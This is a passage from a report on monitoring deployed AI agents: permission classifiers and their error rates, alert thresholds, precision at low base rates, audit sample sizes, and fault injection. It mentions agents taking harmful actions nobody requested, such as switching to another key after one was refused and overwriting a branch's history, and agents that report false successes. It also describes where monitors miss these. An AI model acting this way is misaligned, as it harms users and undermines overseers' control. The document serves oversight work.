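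Auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). The comparison probably overstates auto mode's advantage, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. It also doesn't include how many harmless commands auto mode and the testers each refused. The decline during a session is more useful to operators, because it suggests that each unnecessary prompt makes the next important one less effective.

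Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would remove most prompts. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude judged 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents to be irreversible. The figure is rough, because Anthropic saw each call in isolation and couldn't see what happened to it in the customer's systems. Almost half of the calls came from software engineering, and an agent that mainly sends emails or pays refunds would make a much higher share of irreversible calls.

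Experienced users tend to stop approving each step and instead interrupt the agent when something looks wrong. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9% of turns. Interrupting can work during a long programming task, but no one could have interrupted the PocketOS agent within nine seconds.

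### Published error rates

Anthropic has published more figures about its monitor than OpenAI has. Most come from the company itself, which also sells the product.

| Test of auto mode | Who ran it | Dangerous actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees | Anthropic | – | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Anthropic | 17% | – |
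| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | Anthropic | 5.7% | – |
| 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment with testers | Anthropic and a research company | 11% | – |
| Artificial attacks, after improvements | Anthropic and Apollo Research | 7% | – |
| 253 actions after ambiguous requests | Ji and colleagues | 81.0% | 31.9% of those the classifier reviewed |

The 17% figure comes from about nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The sample contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out harm nobody noticed. The 7% figure combines attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the classifier with new ones, so it may be too low for new attacks.

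Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode independently in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, using 128 requests whose purpose was clear but whose exact target, scope or risk was not. Of the resulting actions, 36.8% were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. The classifier reviewed 160 actions and allowed 70.3% of the dangerous ones among them. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the different workload and don't consider the two results contradictory. Anthropic has changed the classifier since their April result.

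Both results suggest that the authorisation statement is the weak point. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the branch's history. A more capable classifier may interpret such requests better, but there is less to interpret if the user names the branch and the permitted operation.

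Two other figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Anthropic cites the company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions include a block, as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of calls, about 10% of 26-call sessions would include at least one false block. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users mostly chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a language model did the grading.

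OpenAI gives no error rates for its monitor. It recreated a few situations in which the model had misbehaved and reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity, although one was a command that would have killed every process the agent had permission to stop if it hadn't timed out. The test used known incidents, which had also guided the design of the safeguards, so it can't measure how many new kinds of harmful action the monitor would miss.

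## Setting alert levels and measuring what monitoring misses

Researchers usually test monitors on data in which harmful runs are common. Such runs are often rare in live use, so most of a monitor's alerts may be false even if it did well in a test. The operator also knows only about the harm that someone has noticed, and has to estimate the rest.

### Error tracking as a detector of harm

In this invented example, a shop's agent completes 10,000 runs in a month, and 50 of them are harmful. The base rate, the share of all runs that are harmful, is 0.5%. A tool call raises an error in 500 of the runs, and 5 of those 500 are harmful.

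| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 5 | 495 | 500 |
| No error | 45 | 9,455 | 9,500 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful runs that a monitor flags, and precision is the share of flagged runs that are harmful. If the shop treated every error as a sign of harm, recall would be 10% (5 of 50) and precision 1% (5 of 500). An employee who read all 500 flagged runs would find 5 harmful ones and miss the 45 that raised no error.

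A run without errors is only slightly less likely to be harmful than the average run. The chance that a run is harmful is 0.50% overall and 0.47% (45 of 9,500) when the error tracker shows no error.

Now suppose the shop adds a reviewer, such as a language model that reads every trace, which flags 80% of harmful runs and 2% of harmless ones. It catches 40 harmful runs and misses 10, but it also flags 199 harmless runs, so its precision is 17% (40 of 239). Precision is this low, even though the reviewer wrongly flags only one harmless run in 50, because there are 199 harmless runs for every harmful one. A run that the reviewer passes has a 0.10% chance of being harmful (10 of 9,761), about a fifth of the rate for all runs.

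In general, if p is the base rate, r the recall and f the share of harmless runs that the monitor flags, then:

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

When harm is rare, precision depends mostly on the base rate and the ratio of r to f. In this example, the ratio is about 2 for errors and 40 for the reviewer. At a base rate of 0.5%, the ratio would have to be 199 for half of the flags to be right.

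### When errors would be a good signal

The next table keeps the 50 harmful runs in 10,000 but changes how many runs of each kind raise an error.

| Harmful runs with the signal | Harmless runs with the signal | Precision | Harm among runs without the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 495 | 1.0% | 0.47% |
| 25 | 495 | 4.8% | 0.26% |
| 40 | 495 | 7.5% | 0.11% |
| 40 | 50 | 44% | 0.10% |
| 20 | 10 | 67% | 0.30% |

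If 40 of the 50 harmful runs raised an error, a run without errors would be about as safe as one the reviewer had passed. But only 7.5% of the runs with errors would be harmful, because timeouts and rejected arguments also produce errors in 495 harmless runs.

Precision is high only in the last two rows, where harmless runs rarely show the signal. An operator can improve precision by alerting on a specific sequence instead of on any error, such as a refused key followed by a call with a different key, as at PocketOS. The last row assumes such a sequence occurs in 20 harmful runs and 10 harmless ones. That would justify an immediate alert, although the alert would miss 30 harmful runs.

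### How often failed runs contain errors

No published study seems to measure whether harmful runs raise errors more often than harmless ones, so we can't tell which row is closest to real agents. A few studies compare failed runs with successful ones, but this is only a rough substitute, because many failed runs harm nobody and a successful run can be harmful, as in run D.

The closest comparison comes from *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026). An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 330 tasks in ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage IT requests, and completed 73.6% of them. Almost all its tool calls were requests to the platform's API. Errors made up a similar share of the calls in failed and successful tasks. The researchers conclude that the agent generally recovered from individual errors and failed for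 other reasons.

In some tasks, the agent had to act as another user. The platform returned status 200 when the agent requested the switch, but the switch never took effect, and the agent failed all of these tasks.

This comparison covers one model and counts errors per call, so it doesn't show what share of failed runs contained at least one error. Bechard and colleagues also checked only whether the requested change existed, not whether the agent had changed anything else. In a separate audit of every request that changed data, they found few unintended changes.

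A second study found a stronger link between errors and failure. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B as a customer-service agent on τ-bench. One of their detectors flags a run if any tool call returned an error. On 165 runs, it had an AUROC of 0.684 (95% interval 0.563 to 0.805). For a yes-or-no signal, that score means the percentage of runs with errors was about 37 points higher among failed runs than among successful ones. In a larger pool, 73 failed runs contained no tool error. The paper's tables imply that this pool had about 253 failed runs, so roughly 29% of the failures had no tool error.

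These figures may not carry over to better agents, because the model failed 87% of the 165 tasks and 72% of its tool results in retail tasks were errors. Retail tasks had more errors and more failures than airline tasks, so part of the link between errors and failures may come from the mix of tasks.

*StateMirror* (2026) measures hallucinated tool calls in coding agents, a related signal. These calls rest on wrong assumptions about the agent's environment and are not the same as raised errors. Across 4,398 runs, at least one occurred in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones. These shares imply that about 81% of all runs failed, compared with about 86% of runs with a hallucinated call, so the signal adds little information about whether a run failed.

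Other published figures are easy to misread. In *EmailBench* (2026), a test of email agents, between 94.1% and 99.7% of tool calls succeeded, depending on the model. This rate is based on the API's responses, not on whether the calls matched the user's task. An earlier analysis counted every batch move by Claude Sonnet 4.5 as failed because it treated an empty list of failures as an error. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) reports "tool failure" in 95.4% of the runs that did not pass its tests, but it uses the term for missing, incomplete or misdirected changes to calendars, notes and emails, which may not produce an error message.

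### Choosing an alert level

Many monitors give each run a score, and the operator decides how high the score must be to trigger an alert. Naagarajan and Streif set this level using only runs known to be successful. They decide what share of successful runs the monitor may flag, say 10%, and choose the score that only 10% of the known successful runs exceed.

At that setting, their combined detector caught 63.2% of failures. It uses tool errors, the agent's text and the model's internal activations, which operators who rent a model through an API usually can't read. In the test, 98% of its flags were correct, because most of the runs had failed. If only 5% of runs failed, 25% of its flags would be correct, and if 1% failed, 6% would be. A stricter alert level that flags only 5% of good runs lowers the share of failures caught to 57.6% and raises the share of correct flags at a 1% failure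 rate to 10%.

The same adjustment applies to Advani's word-counting classifier for false successes. The table shows three alert levels for 1,000 runs with 70 false successes, and what the precision would be if false successes were ten times rarer.

| Flags | False successes found | Precision at a 7% base rate | Precision at 0.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36 | 72% | 19% |
| 100 | 50 | 50% | 9% |
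| 200 | 62 | 31% | 4% |

The last column assumes the classifier still finds the same share of false successes and flags the same share of other runs. At the middle level, it flags about 5.3% of the other runs, so in 10,000 runs with 70 false successes, it would flag about 50 of the false successes and 530 other runs. Precision would fall from 50% to about 9%.

Additional flags find fewer and fewer false successes. The first 50 flags find 36, the next 50 find 14 and the next 100 find only 12. Suppose a shop pays 3 euros to review each flag and loses 20 euros for each false success it misses. Going from 50 to 100 flags costs 150 euros and saves 280, but going from 100 to 200 costs 300 euros and saves only 240, so the middle level of 100 flags is the best of the three. If false successes were ten times rarer, only the strictest level would be worth its cost.

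Staff time also limits the number of alerts. At five minutes per flag, the invented reviewer's 239 flags take an employee about 20 hours. Naagarajan and Streif recommend setting the alert level by how many alerts staff can handle, and using the scores to decide which runs a person reads first. They also found that failed runs were longer than successful ones in airline tasks but slightly shorter in retail tasks. An alert on unusually long runs therefore needs a separate level for each kind of task, and may not work for some kinds.

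High recall is not enough if the monitor also flags many good runs. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, a judge that saw the results of a consistency check flagged 82.4% of the runs with a fault, slightly more than the invented reviewer's 80%, but it also flagged 13.9% of the runs without one. At those rates, the shop, which has 50 harmful runs, would get about 1,420 flags, and only 3% of them would be right.

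Operators can't take the base rate from someone else's study, because the rate varies too much. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 170 silent failures in 1,030 coding-agent runs on security-related tasks. That is 17%, or 33 times the rate in the invented shop.

### Auditing runs that nobody flagged

To estimate how many harmful runs a monitor misses, the operator can have someone check each run in a random sample of n unflagged runs. If none is harmful, the true share of harmful runs among all unflagged runs could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. This is because the chance of drawing n harmless runs when a share p is harmful is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

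If an employee at the shop checks 600 of the 9,761 unflagged runs and finds no harm, up to about 0.5% of the unflagged runs, or 49, could still be harmful. The reviewer caught 40 harmful runs, so if it missed 49, its recall would be 45% instead of 80%. In the invented case it missed only 10, and an audit of 600 runs would find none of them about half the time. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the employee would have to check about 2,500 of the 9,761 runs without finding harm, or about 3,000 if the pool were much larger.

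If the audit of 600 runs finds one harmful run, the best estimate is 16 misses, but the upper limit rises to about 77.

These limits assume that auditors recognise every harmful run. If they recognise only 80%, the upper limit after a clean audit of 600 runs rises from 49 to 61. An auditor who reads only the trace will probably pass run E, so auditors also need the payment service's ledger, the customer's login and the shop's rules.

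Auditors should also use questions with checkable answers. Kaynar and colleagues compared two ways of having language models label the same runs. When two models sorted the runs by type of behaviour, their kappa was 0.58 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When the models compared the agent's answer with the known correct one, kappa was 0.91. "Did the money go to the customer who wrote in?" is therefore a better audit question than "Did the agent act carelessly?"

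A simple random sample contains few of the runs where a mistake would be most serious. Suppose 1,000 of the shop's unflagged runs included a costly or irreversible action, such as a large refund or an email to a customer. The table shows two ways to divide 600 checks between these runs and the rest, and how many harmful runs each group could still contain if the audit finds none.

| Division of the 600 checks | 1,000 costly or irreversible runs | 8,761 other runs |
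|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the number of runs | 61 checks, up to 48 harmful runs | 539 checks, up to 49 harmful runs |
| More checks on costly runs | 400 checks, up to 7 harmful runs | 200 checks, up to 130 harmful runs |

The second division gives a much tighter limit where mistakes matter most, but a looser one elsewhere. The operator has to weight the results to estimate the total number of misses, because each costly run in the sample represents 2.5 runs and each of the others represents about 44. If the auditor found one harmful run in each group, the estimate would be 46 misses, compared with 33 without the weights.

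Customer complaints give another way to estimate recall. If 10 customers complain about harmful runs and the reviewer had already flagged 8 of those runs, its recall for harm that customers complain about is around 80%. With only 10 cases, the true figure could be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The estimate also leaves out harm that customers don't notice or don't mind, as in runs B and D.

### Planting faults and test cases

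Random audits turn up few harmful runs when harm is rare, so they can't show in detail which kinds a monitor misses. Operators can create more cases by fault injection. To imitate run B, the shop can connect the agent to a test copy of the payment service that ignores the "item" field. For run E, the shop can create two test customers with the same surname and own both accounts, so a refund to the wrong one harms nobody.

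The shop can also test a monitor without running the agent. For run C, someone takes the trace of a correct refund, deletes the refund call and keeps the agent's last message. The shop then gives the monitor both the edited trace and the original, mixed in with ordinary traces. If the monitor flags both, it hasn't detected the fault.

Recall should be calculated only from tests in which the fault occurred. In Kraishan's experiments, the planted wrong value occurred in 97% of trials, but the missing-tool fault occurred in only 71%, because in the others the agent never called the tool. If a monitor flagged 60 of 100 missing-tool trials, and the fault had occurred in all 60, its recall would be 85% (60 of 71), not 60%.

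A perfect score on a few cases is weak evidence. If a monitor catches all 20 planted faults, its recall for faults of that kind could still be as low as 86%. It would have to catch 59 in a row to show that its recall is at least 95%.

Planted cases also tend to make a monitor look better than it is, because the monitor's designers have often thought of the same faults as the people who plant them. SilentGuard, for example, did much worse on the types of fault its designers wrote after finishing it. Planted cases also usually contain one clear mistake in an otherwise ordinary run, while real harm can develop over several steps that each look acceptable.

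Recall on planted cases is therefore probably higher than recall on real harm. But a planted fault that the monitor misses proves that a gap exists. To make the test harder, the shop can ask someone who hasn't seen the monitor's rules to write the cases, or base them on incidents at other companies.

### Time to detection and who noticed

An alert still counts towards recall if it arrives after the harm has become permanent. Operators should therefore record the timeline of each harmful run: when the action took place, when the first signal appeared, when a person read it and when someone repaired the damage. They should also record who or what detected the harm first. If customers usually report harm before any monitor detects it, the monitors are adding little, even if they did well in tests.

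Suppose the shop can cancel a refund within 48 hours, and employees read only 28 of the reviewer's 40 correct flags in that time. The reviewer's recall is 80%, but the shop can reverse only 56% of the harmful runs (28 of 50).

Average time to detection can mislead because it leaves out harm that nobody has found yet. If employees find 30 of March's harmful runs within a day and an audit in June finds 10 more, March's average jumps in June, although the monitoring hasn't become worse. A more useful measure is the share of a month's known harmful runs found within a fixed time, such as 48 hours, updated as more runs are found.

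Records of detection times can also show where to look for hidden faults. In the system that *When Errors Become Narratives* describes, how long a fault stayed hidden depended on its mechanism, not on the complexity of the code. The faults that lasted longest were in the connections between components, where no test ran. An operator with similar records could audit those connections more often and plant more faults there.

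The operator should repeat these measurements when the model, the instructions or the tools change. When Naagarajan and Streif changed only how randomly the agent chose its words, the AUROC of one detector fell from 0.818 to 0.793. It recovered to 0.814 after they recalibrated the detector on successful runs by the changed agent. The drop is small, but replacing the model could have a larger effect.

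### Official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a report on monitoring deployed AI systems in March 2026. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on 87 papers and on three workshops with government staff and outside experts. They divide monitoring into six categories, shown here with a question that each might raise about the refund agent:

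| Category | Question about the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the right customer receive the right amount? |
| Operations | Does the payment service respond? |
| Human factors | Do customers understand what the agent tells them? |
| Security | Can an impostor persuade the agent to pay? |
| Compliance | Does the agent follow the rules on identity checks? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the agent refuse some groups of customers more often than others? |

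Error tracking belongs mostly to operations, so an operator who relies on it alone covers little of the list.

The report documents problems but not how operators can solve them. Workshop participants said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring methods, and it was often unclear what to monitor or what to do about an anomaly. They also lacked reliable correct answers for checking a live system's output. A random audit provides such answers on a small scale. Logs were hard to collect from systems spread over many machines. One participant expected users to ignore automatic feedback surveys unless they were unhappy, which would bias any estimate based on complaints.

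Rao and colleagues say it is still an open question how often to monitor and how to balance automated and human checks. They also say thresholds are needed to trigger a review when performance falls, but their report doesn't propose an alert level or an audit size.

The workshops took place in April and May 2025, and the literature review stopped that June, so the findings predate most of the agents and experiments of 2026. The report doesn't measure how many organisations face each problem. It refers to a separate memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, for the continuous monitoring requirements for US federal agencies.
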